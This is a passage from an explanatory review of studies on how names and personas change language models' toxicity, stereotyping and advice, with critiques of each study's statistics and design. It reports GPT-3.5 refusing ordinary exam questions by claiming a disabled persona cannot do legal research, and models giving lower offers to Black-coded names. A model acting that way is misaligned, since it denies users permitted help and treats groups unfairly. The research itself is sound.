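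Readers can notice that mistake because they know the facts about Franco, but they have no facts to check an ordinary name against. If the authors' theory is right, a model that associated a group of names with bad character would give more hostile replies under those names. The authors could have tested this on their 12 ordinary names, but they report no such test.

### Do the dictators explain the gender gap?

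Male personas scored 0.26 for toxicity and female personas 0.22, a difference that Deshpande and colleagues call statistically significant. ChatGPT also answered slightly more often when given a male persona, 67% of the time compared with 63% for a female one.

All 15 dictators on the list are men, and they averaged 0.40, so they could have produced the whole gap. The paper doesn't say whether the male average includes them. If it does, and if every persona counts equally, it covers 42 historical figures, of whom 15 were dictators and 27 were not. The average for those 27 men would then be

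(42 × 0.26 − 15 × 0.40) / 27 ≈ 0.18.

Adding the six men with ordinary names gives about 0.20 for all the men who weren't dictators. On either calculation, these men would score lower than the women, reversing the gap.

The paper's other averages suggest, however, that the researchers left the dictators out of the male average. Apart from the dictators, the list has 54 historical figures, half of them men and half women. Combining the published averages for politicians, journalists, athletes and businesspeople gives about 0.24 for these 54 people, which is what we would expect if the men averaged 0.26 and the women 0.22. If the 0.26 included the dictators, the average for the 54 would be only about 0.20.

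The dictators probably don't explain the gap. They could do so only if both gender averages included the 12 ordinary names and those names averaged about 0.08. That would make the names less toxic than ChatGPT with no persona, which is hard to believe when even "a normal person" scored 0.14, although rounding in the published figures makes the 0.08 estimate imprecise.

There are better reasons to doubt that ChatGPT was generally more hostile as a man. Male and female personas both scored 0.13 in the sentence continuations, and individual men differed far more from one another than men did from women. Among the five male politicians the paper compares, Nelson Mandela scored 0.13, Jawaharlal Nehru 0.14, Pierre Trudeau 0.20, Winston Churchill 0.23 and Richard Nixon 0.35. With that much variation, a gap of 0.04 between two groups of about 30 people could come from who happened to be on the list.

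The significance test does not rule this out. The reported uncertainty of each gender's average is less than 0.005, which is far too small for a calculation based on about 30 varied people, so the test must have treated the thousands of replies as separate pieces of evidence. It therefore shows that these men scored higher than these women, but a different list might give a different answer. It is also unclear who the women were, because the appendix prints replies from five Democratic politicians, including Hillary Clinton and Kamala Harris, who are missing from the list of personas.

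The political comparisons have the same weakness. Republican politicians scored 0.27 and Democrats 0.25, but liberal journalists scored 0.30 and conservative ones 0.29.

The difference in refusals may be more robust. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models*, reused most of these personas with four Chinese models and found more refusals under female personas wherever the difference was significant. But most of their male and female personas were also famous people, so their result can't be attributed to the gender of a name either.

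### Toxicity by a persona and toxicity about a group

Each reply in the study has a speaker and a topic. When ChatGPT insults lawyers while playing a critic, the reply's toxicity score counts towards both the critic's average and the average for lawyers. An invented example shows how this works.

| Persona | About engineers | About lawyers | Average by persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| A coach | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
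| A critic | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Average about the topic | 0.4 | 0.6 | |

Each row shows toxicity by a persona, such as how hostile ChatGPT was when it spoke as the critic. Each column shows toxicity about a group, such as how hostile ChatGPT was when it spoke about lawyers. The score of 0.6 for lawyers doesn't measure how ChatGPT would talk if it were playing a lawyer.

The threefold gap between races is in the second kind of toxicity, toxicity about a group. The researchers asked every persona to say something bad about each of ten races. Averaged over the personas, the toxicity scores ranged from 0.10 for "African", the lowest, to 0.29 for "Northern European". The study has no data on how ChatGPT would speak as an African or a Black American.

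The study compared toxicity both by the gender of the persona ChatGPT adopted and by the gender of the people it was talking about. ChatGPT was more toxic when speaking as men than as women, and more toxic when speaking about men and non-binary people than about women. A headline such as "ChatGPT is more toxic for men" could refer to either result.

Deshpande and colleagues were surprised by the direction of these results, because men and Northern Europeans usually receive less abuse online than other groups. The pattern did not hold everywhere, since bisexual and asexual people drew more hostility than heterosexual people. The researchers suggest that the results came from OpenAI's training, which rewarded the kinds of reply that human raters preferred. If the raters had objected more often to insults about some groups, the training would have made ChatGPT less likely to insult those groups.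 This is plausible, but the researchers had no access to the ratings and offer it as a hypothesis. They also don't report how often ChatGPT refused for each race, which might have shown such a difference.

When ChatGPT spoke as a dictator, it was more hostile about countries in Europe and the Americas than about countries in Africa and Asia. The researchers noticed particularly high scores for countries associated with colonial powers, although the requests hadn't mentioned politics. The speaker and the topic may interact here. Several of the dictators built their public speeches around attacks on Western powers, and a model imitating them would likely do the same. If so, a country's average score depends partly on which speakers were chosen.

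The authors concluded from these results that training on human ratings works like a series of patches, each covering the problems that somebody thought to test. They wanted companies to publish specification sheets for language models with toxicity test results, much as transistor makers publish a maximum current.

Deshpande and colleagues say on their project page that the study was inspired by the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles that the White House published in October 2022. In *Anthropomorphization of AI*, they argue that toxicity about a group directly violates the blueprint's principle against algorithmic discrimination. They describe toxicity by a persona as discrimination "of the second order", because ChatGPT portrays some kinds of people as nastier than others.

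That concern is reasonable for race-coded names. If a chatbot became hostile whenever it played someone called Lakisha, it would be spreading a stereotype about Black women, even if it never mentioned them. The paper's own examples are less convincing. It compares journalists with businesspeople and Churchill with Mandela, but the blueprint lists groups of a different kind, such as races, religions and age groups.

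### Twelve names, each with a country

The personas closest to an identity-coded name are the 12 ordinary names. There is one man and one woman for each of six places:

- Alexander and Anastasia from Russia
- Victor and Isabelle from France
- Muhammad and Fatima from "Arabia"
- Kai and Yumi from Japan
- Amit and Aparna from India
- Gustavo and Larissa from Brazil

Deshpande and colleagues included ordinary names "to study the effect of the stereotypical cultures associated with names", but the April 2023 version of their paper doesn't report that effect. Its tables give averages for dictators, journalists and other groups of famous people, and for several of the character labels, but not for the ordinary names. The abstract of the December 2023 version repeats the sixfold and threefold figures and doesn't mention ordinary names.

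A shortage of data was not the reason. If the replies were spread evenly over the personas, each persona produced 3,605 comments on topics and 2,000 sentence continuations. Ordinary names would then account for about 67,000 replies, more than enough to calculate an average.

The paper's sample replies show that these personas changed ChatGPT's style. As Muhammad from Arabia, it wrote in the English of old Bible translations, with "verily" and "ye". As Isabelle from France, it began with "mon dieu", and as Larissa from Brazil, it switched to Portuguese. Some of this is close to caricature, and it is reasonable evidence that a first name and a country were enough to make this model produce a cultural stereotype.

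The samples can't show which names led to more toxic replies. Isabelle's reply scored 0.51 and Larissa's 0.87, but Isabelle's was about an adjective and Larissa's was about a man from Norway. The researchers had also picked these replies as examples of toxic output, so the replies are weak evidence of what ChatGPT usually wrote under each name.

Even a full table of averages would have left the effect of the names uncertain. "Amit from India" contains both a name and a country, and ChatGPT might have written the same thing for "a man from India". To separate the two, the researchers would have needed prompts with only the name, prompts with only the country, and perhaps an unexpected pairing such as "Amit from France". With only one man and one woman from each place, they also couldn't have distinguished the effect of a group from that of a single name, which can be unusual for its group,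 as Aisha's low callback rate was in the résumé experiment.

None of the 12 personas has a surname, and the researchers didn't choose the names to suggest a race within the United States. Nobody checked how Americans would classify Kai or Victor, whereas Bertrand and Mullainathan had checked their names in Chicago. The study therefore doesn't compare names like Lakisha with names like Emily.

The researchers asked the personas to talk about 20 names, including Jamal, which stood for a Black American man in the résumé experiment. In this study he is "Jamal from Saudi Arabia". The paper's table of average toxicity by kind of topic has no score for the names.

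## Do ordinary names change how newer models speak?

The evidence on ordinary names is mostly indirect. Deshpande and colleagues had ChatGPT speak under 12 ordinary names but published no toxicity averages for them. A better experiment would tell a current chatbot to speak as Lakisha Booker, Emily Schroeder and dozens of other people with race- and gender-coded full names, then compare the toxicity of its replies. Very few researchers, if any, have published such an experiment. The nearest studies use first names from other countries, state each person's race alongside the name, or measure something other than toxicity. Much of the newer work on personas tells the model what race to be instead of giving it a name.

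### First names with toxicity scores

The 2023 study *Are Personalized Stochastic Parrots More Dangerous?* comes closest to this method. Its researchers took the 12 names from Deshpande and colleagues, such as Yumi from Japan, and added about 150 other personas. They told ChatGPT and two small open models, Alpaca and Vicuna, to "speak like" each persona and answer a line of dialogue in one sentence. They also tested BlenderBot with a slightly different instruction.

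The toxicity test used 1,000 very toxic prompts, and a reply passed if Perspective API scored it below 0.5. Across the four models, an average of 87.6% of replies passed without a persona and 83.1% with one. Ordinary names may not have contributed to the drop, because the personas also included Adolf Hitler and Benito Mussolini.

The 12 names also have the same weaknesses as in Deshpande and colleagues' experiment. The later study provides more evidence about race where it used labels instead of names. In a test of offensiveness that mixed everyday conversation with toxic prompts, ChatGPT passed 94.6% of the time as a White person, 96.6% as an Asian person and 85.3% as a Black person. Its failure rate as a Black person was almost three times its rate as a White person.

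That is a large gap, but one of the paper's examples suggests that a classifier can mistake style for hostility. Speaking as "a lower class person", ChatGPT reworded a sentence about a warning shot in broad dialect, calling it a "big ol' warning". The researchers present this reply as an example of harm, although it insults nobody. The pass rates come from a different classifier, but similar mistakes could have lowered the Black persona's rate.

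### Full names in a conversation about hiring

In *They are uncultured*, Dammu, Jung and colleagues (2024) used first and last names and also scored toxicity. They had eight models write conversations between two coworkers about a job applicant. Six were small open models, such as Llama 2 and Vicuna, and the others were GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo. All eight are now several generations old.

The prompt named both colleagues and the applicant. It also stated that the colleagues were, for example, White. One colleague asked about the applicant, and the other answered that he seemed qualified and appeared to be Black. The model wrote the rest. Half of the conversations were about race and half about caste, with Brahmins, who have historically held positions of power in India, and Dalits, whom the caste system confined to menial work. The researchers generated 30 conversations for each combination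 of model, topic and job:

8 models × 2 topics × 4 jobs × 30 = 1,920 conversations.

These conversations were mild by the usual measures. The average toxicity score from Perspective API was 0.11 for race and 0.13 for caste, well below 0.3, the paper's threshold for review by a human moderator. Average scores from a second toxicity classifier, Detoxify, rounded to 0.00. The conversations scored 0.55 for politeness, on a scale where 0.5 is neutral and 1 is polite.

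Dammu and colleagues argue that these tools missed most of the harm. Drawing on social psychology, they defined seven kinds of covert harm, such as doubting a group's competence or morals, treating the group as a threat, and reducing someone's chance of a job because of their group. They had GPT-4-Turbo look for these harms, and it found at least one in 47.8% of the conversations about race and 68.9% of those about caste. In one conversation, a colleague worries that a Black software developer would have trouble communicating with a mostly White team. This remark could keep the developer from being hired, but it contains no rude words and little else for a toxicity classifier to detect.

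The example illustrates their point well, but the percentages are less certain. Three experts rated 100 of the conversations, and GPT-4-Turbo's ratings matched theirs between 76% and 93% of the time, depending on the kind of harm. The researchers tried 31 sets of instructions for GPT-4-Turbo on those same 100 conversations and kept the best, so it may have been less accurate on the rest. They also counted even the mildest level of harm on a four-point scale. GPT-4-Turbo rated its own conversations as well as the other models', which might have helped it appear the least harmful. But GPT-3.5-Turbo also had a clean record on race, so bias towards its own conversations is probably not the whole explanation.

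Whatever the true percentages are, the experiment can't show how the names affected the responses, because the prompt also stated everyone's race or caste and a colleague had just brought up the applicant's. A model that continues such a conversation naturally will often respond to that remark. The researchers' prompts are neutral, as they call them, in the sense that they didn't ask for anything harmful, but the researchers ran no version without the remark. They compare race with caste and one model with another, but they don't compare speakers with Black names to speakers with White names. In the examples they print, White colleagues discuss a Black applicant, so any hostility comes from a White persona.

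### A senator on the list of Black names

The name list would have been a problem in an experiment that relied on names alone. It has ten men's names for each group. The Black names include Denzel Gibson, DeAndre Wilson and Lamar Alexander. Lamar Alexander is also the name of a White former US senator from Tennessee. The White names include Greg Chappel, which is one letter short of Greg Chappell, a former Australian cricket captain.

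The list's compiler may have thought of Lamar as a Black man's first name and Alexander as a plausible surname, but a language model's training text probably contains a great deal about Senator Lamar Alexander. If researchers told a model to speak as Lamar Alexander without stating a race, it might imitate an elderly White politician, and they would count its replies as about a tenth of their evidence on Black names. The name Prince caused a similar problem in the BlenderBot study.

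The mistake probably had little effect on Dammu and colleagues' experiment, because the prompt told the model that Lamar Alexander was Black. Still, the appendix that lists the names doesn't describe any check of how people or models understand them. A researcher could catch this kind of mistake by searching for each full name or asking the model who the person is.

### Names compared with labels

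Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, tested whether a name and a label for the same group produce the same character. They used five open models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 families. Their 15 groups combined five races or ethnicities (Asian, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and White) with three genders (women, men and nonbinary people).

One prompt might call a persona "a Hispanic woman" and another might call the same persona "Ms. Garcia". The researchers used a title and surname rather than first names like Lakisha or Emily, partly because first names can misrepresent nonbinary people. Each model then wrote a description of itself and a social media profile, both in character.

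To measure stereotyping, Lutz and colleagues counted marked words, which appear significantly more often in one group's texts than in a reference group's (White people or men). They first deleted any description of the group that the model had repeated from the prompt. Marked words for Black women included "resilience", "strength" and "ancestors", and those for Hispanic men included "family" and "salsa". None of these words is an insult, but a model that describes every Black woman as resilient may be reducing her to her race.

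Names led to fewer marked words than labels in all five models. The paper shows the averages only in a chart, but it gives figures for how unevenly the marked words were spread across the 15 groups. The table shows this spread for self-descriptions as a standard deviation, which measures how far groups typically are from their average. The figures follow from the paper's statistical model and apply to prompts beginning with "You are".

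| Model | Spread with a label | Spread with a name | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3, 70B | 14.3 | 8.4 | 41% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 7.2 | 4.0 | 44% |
| OLMo 2, 32B | 12.7 | 5.4 | 57% |
| OLMo 2, 7B | 6.9 | 3.4 | 51% |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 24.7 | 13.3 | 46% |

Replacing the label with a name cut the differences between groups roughly in half. The percentages are approximate because the statistical model assumes that names have the same effect on long and short texts. For the short social media profiles, it predicts a spread slightly below zero in both OLMo models, which is impossible. But the reduction was statistically significant in every language model. Lutz and colleagues also mention that other researchers found a similar effect with first names.

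Using names also nearly eliminated the models' lapses into other languages. All the prompts were in English, but without names, some models wrote in another language when they spoke as a Hispanic person. They hardly ever did so when speaking as anyone else.

### Why names might produce fewer stereotypes

Lutz and colleagues had expected something like this. In the training text, a phrase such as "a Hispanic woman" often appears in discussions of Hispanic women as a group, so it may prompt a model to generalise. "Ms. Garcia" is more likely to appear in a story about one person, such as a dentist or a neighbour.

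The models also may not always have recognised the group a name was meant to signal. Lutz and colleagues took their surnames from US census data, and the models sometimes treated surnames associated with Black Americans as French. One described Mr. Jeanbaptiste as a history enthusiast from Paris. Such a description will contain few stereotypes about Black Americans, but only because the model took the name to be French.

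The study's design may also have favored names over labels. For each group, the researchers collected 100 replies to a single label but ten replies to each of ten names. Ten different prompts would tend to produce more varied text than one repeated prompt, even if the names had no association with race. This probably made the replies under names look more diverse, and it may have reduced the number of marked words. A fairer comparison would use ten labels for each group, though there may not be ten natural ways to write "a Hispanic woman".

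Less stereotyped characters were not more accurate, at least in the smaller OLMo, the model that did best overall. Lutz and colleagues had the models answer survey questions in character and measured how far the answers were from those of real Americans in the same group. Under the ordinary "You are" prompt, the average distance was 0.14 with either a name or a label, compared with 0.25 for random answers. When the prompt was written as an interview, labels did slightly better than names, with a distance of 0.12.

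Lutz and colleagues' results suggest that a test with names will usually find smaller differences between groups than a test with labels. But the study did not measure toxicity, and a chatbot could avoid stereotypes about Ms. Garcia and still be rude when it speaks as her.

### Personas and toxicity in newer models

Personas in general could still make models more toxic in 2025. Liu and colleagues repeated much of the 2023 ChatGPT study in Chinese, using four models from Chinese companies and nearly 1.5 million replies about 240 social groups. They divided each persona's toxicity score by the same model's score without a persona.

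The effect of a persona varied widely by model. When asked for something toxic, Qwen typically had a toxicity score about nine times as high under "a hateful person" as under no persona. DeepSeek's score rose more than tenfold under "a nasty person", even with some milder requests. Hunyuan's score typically rose by at most 30%, even under "a horrible person". Hunyuan also refused far more often than the other models, and Liu and colleagues think its cautious safety training limited the effect.

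The largest ratio, more than 40, came from Ernie under "a dreadful person". Ernie's score without a persona was close to zero, so a rise from 0.005 to 0.2 would be enough to produce that ratio. Absolute increases in the toxicity score are easier to compare. On average, character labels such as "a nasty person" added about 0.15 in Qwen, 0.2 in Ernie and 0.08 in Hunyuan. In DeepSeek, personas of ancient dictators had the strongest effect, adding almost 0.4.

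Liu and colleagues set these personas with character labels and the names of famous people, not with race-coded names. They included at least one ordinary name, Kai from Japan, under which the models sometimes replied in Japanese. But they don't discuss how toxic the models were under ordinary names, so the study mainly confirms that a model will still play an unpleasant character when prompted to.

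A description of someone's personality can have a similar effect. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Personality Traits on LLM Bias and Toxicity*, gave GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 a personality but no name or race, and found that bias and toxicity changed in all three. In one test, the right answer to every question was that there wasn't enough information to tell, and a score of 100 meant every answer followed a stereotype. A disagreeable personality raised Llama's score from 1.5 to 6.4 and GPT-4o-mini's from 1.6 to 3.4. If a model associates a name with a disagreeable person, the name might therefore affect how the model speaks, but the study didn't test that.

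### Emotional tone when the prompt states a race

The most recent comparison of Black and White personas, *Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models* (AldDahoul, Tan and Zaki, 2026), described the personas by race, gender and age rather than by name. It prompted four small models (GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 4 Scout and Nemotron 3 Nano) to pretend to be, for example, a 25-year-old Black male. The 12 personas covered three races, two genders and two ages.

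The researchers gave each model 600 news headlines, half of them false, and asked how the persona felt. On each of six scales, the model chose one of three options, such as calm, neutral or angry. The order of the options can affect a model's choice, so the researchers tried all six possible orders and kept an answer only if at least four runs agreed. They also tested each headline with and without a note that fact-checkers had confirmed it as true or false.

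Of the 96 comparisons between Black and White personas, 92 were reliable enough to interpret. The difference was statistically significant in 84 of these, and in 82 of those 84 the models gave the Black personas the more negative emotions. Both exceptions came from Claude, after it was told that a headline was false.

The typical odds ratio was about 0.6. If half of the White persona's answers on a scale were positive, about 37% of the Black persona's would be. The gap was much wider on some scales, and anger had one of the widest. AlDahoul and colleagues point out that this resembles an old stereotype of Black people as angry.

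The subject of the news doesn't explain the gap. The researchers set aside the 42 headlines about race, immigration or policing, since a model might portray a Black man as more upset by such news, and the gap was just as large for the remaining 558. Fact-checking didn't remove the gap either. When GPT-5.4 mini had information that a headline was false, the difference in confidence between its White and Black personas grew from 0.14 to 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 2.

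This is strong evidence that recent models still use a stated race to predict someone's emotions. It isn't evidence of toxicity, because the models only picked words from a list, and a chatbot can report that its character is frightened or exhausted without being rude. Names may not produce as large a gap. Lutz and colleagues found much smaller differences with names than with labels, although they used other models and another task.

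### Aggression in AI companions

Some companies have released chatbots with a name and a stated race. In 2023, Meta introduced Liv, an AI profile on its social networks that described herself as a "proud Black queer momma of two" and talked about her mother's fried chicken. Meta shut the profile down in 2025 after critics called it a caricature.

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Stereotypically Yours*, begin with Liv and then test what they call race-coded companions. Their prompts state the race directly, as in "You are a lower-income Black woman", and give no name. They created 300 personas from combinations of race, gender, income and age, and had three models fill in two psychological questionnaires as each persona. One questionnaire measured submissiveness, and the other measured aggression on a scale from 29 to 145, with statements such as "I can't help getting into arguments when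 people disagree with me".

The table shows the average aggression scores.

| Race in the prompt | GPT-5-nano | Ministral-14B | Qwen 3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 96.9 | 76.3 | 94.2 |
| Asian | 89.1 | 84.0 | 97.4 |
| Black | 100.5 | 97.1 | 103.2 |
| Hispanic | 99.4 | 97.2 | 103.3 |
| Indigenous | 103.3 | 108.2 | 106.9 |

Ministral had by far the largest gap between Black and White personas, at about 21 points. Its Black personas scored slightly lower than those of the other two models, and the gap was so wide because its White personas were unusually peaceful. Reporting only the differences between groups would have hidden this. All three models made Asian personas more submissive than White ones.

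Wang and colleagues conclude that GPT-5-nano showed no reliable difference in aggression between Black and White personas. The scores for Black and White men differed by only about one point, but in the same statistical model, Black women scored about six points higher than White women. The evidence that the effect of race differed between women and men is borderline, so the gap between the women may not be real. Still, it is the comparison closest to Lakisha and Emily, and a test that used only men's names, as Dammu and colleagues did, would have missed the gap.

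Questionnaire answers are also weak evidence of how a persona talks in conversation. A persona that says it gets into arguments may still be polite when someone asks it for a recipe. Wang and colleagues didn't measure the toxicity of anything the personas wrote freely.

Income had a more consistent effect on aggression than race did. Lower-income personas scored about 13 points higher than middle-income ones in GPT-5-nano and Ministral, and about 8 points higher in Qwen. The researchers suspect that GPT-5-nano's developers trained it specifically to avoid racial stereotypes, leaving class stereotypes in place. If so, the income a name suggests could affect a model's aggression even when the race it suggests does not.

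## Does a name change the quality or tone of the answer?

A chatbot can stay polite under every name and still treat some names differently, for instance by getting more questions wrong or recommending a lower price. Researchers have looked for such differences when the name belongs to the speaker, the user or a person under discussion. The largest experiments on users and people under discussion used names, but the main experiment on the speaker's accuracy used labels such as "a woman".

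### Exam questions in character

In *Bias Runs Deep*, Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) tested whether a persona makes a chatbot worse at reasoning. They gave four models 19 personas, including "an African person", "a woman", "a physically-disabled person" and "a lifelong Republican", and asked each persona questions from 24 datasets. Most of the datasets came from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams in subjects such as law, chemistry and history. The questions had right answers, so the results don't depend on a toxicity classifier.

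The researchers wrote three versions of the system prompt, one of which told the model that its replies should "closely mirror the knowledge and abilities of this persona". They ran each version three times and averaged the nine results. They also tested "a human" as a persona and found that accuracy did not differ significantly from using no persona, so any drop below this baseline was due to the particular identity, not role-play in general.

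In GPT-3.5, the main model tested, accuracy fell by more than 35% for the physically disabled persona and for "a religious person". These drops are relative, so going from 60 correct answers out of 100 with the human persona to 39 with the disabled persona would be a 35% drop.

Race and gender mattered much less in this model. The man, woman and Caucasian personas showed no significant drop overall. The African persona did significantly worse than the human one on four of the 24 datasets. The Asian persona's score fell by almost 20% on some datasets but hardly changed overall.

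Refusals made up 58% of the disabled persona's errors, but less than 11% for personas defined by race, gender or politics. Given a law question, for example, GPT-3.5 replied that as a physically disabled person it was unable to carry out legal research. The same model rejected this stereotype when the researchers asked about it directly. A user would have trouble noticing the errors that weren't refusals, because a wrong answer about chemistry doesn't mention the persona.

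Gupta and colleagues report that 80% of the personas showed bias in GPT-3.5, but they counted a persona if its accuracy fell significantly on even one dataset. That is a low bar. Suppose that a persona has no real effect, that each dataset has a 2.5% chance of showing a false drop, and that the datasets are independent. The chance of at least one false drop is then

1 − 0.975²⁴ ≈ 0.46.

The number of affected datasets is more informative. Accuracy differed significantly between the disabled and able-bodied personas on 23 of the 24 datasets, which chance can't explain. The African persona was affected on only four, a much weaker result, though probably not due to chance alone.

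The pattern also varied by model. By the same low threshold, GPT-4-Turbo showed bias for 42% of personas, the fewest of the four models. Llama 2 showed differences by race and by gender on more than half of the datasets, so GPT-3.5's fairly mild results for those groups did not hold for every model at the time.

The researchers told GPT-3.5 not to refuse, not to make stereotypical assumptions, or to treat the persona as no less competent than any human. None of these instructions reliably narrowed the gaps between personas, and the last one widened the gap between an atheist and a religious person. Changing the persona to "a physically disabled historian" for history questions did narrow the gap, but developers can only do that when they know the subject in advance.

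### Would a name have the same effect?

Gupta and colleagues never gave the model a name, and a name would probably have a smaller effect than the labels they used. Lutz and colleagues found that replacing a label with a name cut the differences between groups roughly in half, though they measured stereotyped vocabulary, not accuracy. The largest drops in accuracy in Gupta and colleagues' study came from labels for disability and religion, and a name like Emily Schroeder doesn't indicate whether someone is disabled or devout. The label "an African person" also doesn't closely match what the name Lakisha Booker suggests.

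The wording of the instructions also affects the answers. "Speak exactly like Lakisha Booker" asks for a voice, whereas Gupta and colleagues asked the model to copy a persona's knowledge and abilities. A model that associates a group with low ability would be following that instruction if it deliberately gave wrong answers. This doesn't excuse the stereotype, which came from the model, but the instruction probably made the effect larger than a milder prompt would have. One of the three versions they used raised the disabled persona's average drop in accuracy from 40% to 53%.

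A later experiment with labels had a different result. In *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025), models answered MMLU questions under various personas, and the differences in score were negligible and mostly random. Newer models may be less inclined to play a persona as incompetent. The prompts may also explain the difference. Gupta and colleagues had asked the model to show its work, while this system prompt consisted of "You are", the persona, and an instruction to reply with only a single letter. A model that can only write A, B, C or D has no room to explain that a religious person wouldn't know any physics, or to reason badly in character before choosing.

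The same researchers found much clearer differences when they asked for advice on negotiating a salary. Unlike an exam question, the question of what salary to ask for has no single right answer, so a model's associations with a group can affect its answer more.

### Replaying real requests under another name

ChatGPT can store facts about a user, including their name, and draw on them in later conversations. Eloundou and colleagues at OpenAI used this feature to test, under realistic conditions, how users' names affect its answers.

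For each real request, the researchers stored a user's name, had the model answer, and then repeated the request with a name that suggests another gender or race. They tested six OpenAI models on 66 tasks in nine domains, using names associated with two genders and four races, and collected millions of replies.

There were too many replies for people to read, and many of the requests were private, so the researchers used GPT-4o as an LLM judge. To check for harmful stereotypes, they gave it two replies to the same request, one written for a woman's name and one for a man's. GPT-4o judged whether giving the woman the first reply and the man the second would reflect a harmful stereotype, then judged again with the replies swapped. The score is the rate at which it found a harmful stereotype in the original arrangement minus the rate in the swapped one.

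The subtraction cancels out random variation. Suppose the judge sees 1,000 pairs and finds six that would be stereotypical as they stand and five that would be stereotypical if swapped. The name then accounts for only

(6 − 5) / 1,000 = 0.1%.

The researchers also had people rate some of the pairs, using conversations that were already public. People and GPT-4o agreed more than 90% of the time on gender but less often on race, so the results for race are less certain. If GPT-4o tends to miss racial stereotypes, the measured rate will be low whether or not the replies contain them.

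### Equal quality, different stories

The names made no significant difference to the quality of the replies, and harmful stereotypes were rare. OpenAI put the overall rate at around 0.1%, rising to about 1% in some domains for older models. Rates were highest for GPT-3.5 Turbo and for open-ended tasks with long replies, especially writing a story. Eloundou and colleagues also found that the last stage of training, in which developers reward a model for replies that people prefer, substantially reduced these stereotypes.

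At a rate of 0.1%, a service that answered ten million requests a day from users whose names it knew would give about 10,000 replies a day shaped by a harmful stereotype. Most of the users who got one would never find out, because they would see only their own reply.

Replies differed in more than harmful stereotypes. Those to users with women's names tended to be friendlier and to use simpler language. When users asked for a story, the main character's gender tended to match the one the user's name suggested.

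This is consistent with the finding on quality. Suppose Ashley and Brian each ask for a fairy tale. Ashley gets one about a girl who outwits a dragon, and Brian gets the same plot with a boy. A judge who scores both stories for clarity, accuracy and completeness will rightly give them the same mark, because a quality score isn't designed to detect this difference in content. Similarly, if they ask for "ECE" projects, a list for a kindergarten teacher and a list for an electrical engineer can both be excellent.

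Whether a difference in tone matters depends on the request. Many people would welcome a friendly, simple explanation of how to descale a kettle. But if a chatbot gave women simpler explanations of their own field of work, it would be treating them as less knowledgeable, even if the replies were accurate and polite. An average over 66 tasks mixes these cases together.

Counting harmful stereotypes leaves out differences that nobody would call harmful, such as the heroine in Ashley's story. *Quantifying Fairness in LLMs Beyond Tokens* (2025) describes a way to measure those too, by breaking long replies into separate claims and comparing the claims in pairs of replies, both within and between groups. Differences within a group, such as those between replies to two women's names, set a baseline. A name has affected the content only if replies to a woman's name and a man's name differ by more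 than the baseline. The method doesn't require deciding what counts as harmful, but it also doesn't distinguish harmless differences from damaging ones, so it works best alongside a judge.

### The same test on GPT-5.4

OpenAI has continued to use a version of the test. Its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card*, a safety report published with the model in March 2026, describes conversations in which the user opens with "Hi, I'm" and a name such as Brian or Ashley. After the model greets the user, the user makes a request, such as for a fairy tale. GPT-4o rates the replies for harmful differences. GPT-5.4 did about as well as GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1, or slightly better.

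This is mildly reassuring, but the test is narrower than the original. It compares only men's and women's names, so it gives no evidence about race. It also measures only harmful stereotypes, so a model could pass while writing to Ashley more simply than to Brian.

The choice of requests also limits what readers can conclude from the scores. OpenAI picked more than 600 requests on which an older model, GPT-4o-mini, had often shown bias. It considers them about ten times as hard as ordinary use, so it divides the result by ten to estimate the ordinary rate. A rate of 2% on the test would become 0.2%. This works only if the test is ten times as hard for every model. That may have been roughly true of GPT-4o-mini, but a newer model could have different weaknesses. If GPT-5.4 stereotyped users on requests that GPT-4o-mini had handled well, the test would not detect it.

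### Offers, odds and salaries

The largest differences appeared when the name belonged to someone the user was asking about. Salinas and colleagues asked for a number each time: how much to offer for a used bicycle, car or house, how likely someone was to win a chess match or an election, how early a team would draft an athlete, or what salary to offer a new employee. They wrote 14 situations, counting variations such as three kinds of job and four sports, with three levels of detail for each, which made 42 prompts.

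They took 40 first names from a survey of how Americans perceive names and kept the ones that people most consistently linked to one race. The Black-coded names had the surname Washington and the White-coded names Becker. They left out Denzel Washington, for obvious reasons. Each prompt ran 100 times with each name:

42 prompts × 40 names × 100 = 168,000 replies.

Salinas and colleagues deliberately asked for a number because the yes-or-no questions earlier researchers had often used can miss differences in treatment. A model that would offer one lawyer $80,000 and another $77,000 would answer yes to hiring both. They suspected that this was why one earlier study of résumés had found no racial or gender bias.

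In the purchase prompts, the named person was the seller, so a higher offer benefited that person. GPT-4's results for a bicycle depended a lot on the level of detail.

| What the prompt contained | Example | GPT-4's opening offers |
|---|---|---|
| Only the item | A bicycle | Much higher for White-coded names than Black-coded ones, and higher for men than women |
| A description | A 2021 Trek Verve 3 Disc | Smaller gaps |
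| A description and a price estimate | The same bicycle, with a guide value of $500 | Virtually identical |

The advice was not rude, since the model had to reply with only a number. A buyer who followed GPT-4's suggestion would have made a lower opening offer to a seller named Washington and might have saved money at that seller's expense. A test that measured only how well the chatbot served its user would not have detected this problem.

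In most of the other situations, the answers also disadvantaged people with Black-coded and women's names. The one consistent exception was basketball, where GPT-4 predicted better draft positions for players with Black-coded names. That fits a stereotype too, so the model was probably not just rating every Black-coded name lower.

Salinas and colleagues checked whether a few odd names could have produced the results, as the name Prince did in the BlenderBot study. They averaged the replies for each name, leaving out sports, and Black-coded names scored systematically lower than White-coded ones. This is good evidence that the racial gap doesn't come from a few odd first names. But every Black-coded name had the surname Washington and every White-coded name had the surname Becker, so the surnames could account for some of the gap. They can't explain the gap between men and women, because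 men's and women's names had the same surnames.

### What a price estimate changes

Describing the item didn't always reduce bias. For a house, GPT-4 showed no clear racial gap until the prompt included the size and location, and then it favoured White-coded sellers. Some replies included the assumption that the White seller lived in a neighbourhood with higher prices per square foot. Adding the size and location also reversed the gender gap.

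Adding a number closed the gaps in most situations, and the chess prompt makes it easy to see why. Without any details, the model had nothing to go on except two names, one of which was always the opponent, Greg Baker. The most detailed version gave the named player a rating of 1800 and Greg Baker 1600. Chess ratings have a standard formula for this, in which a player who is 200 points ahead can expect to score

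1 / (1 + 10^(−200/400)) ≈ 0.76

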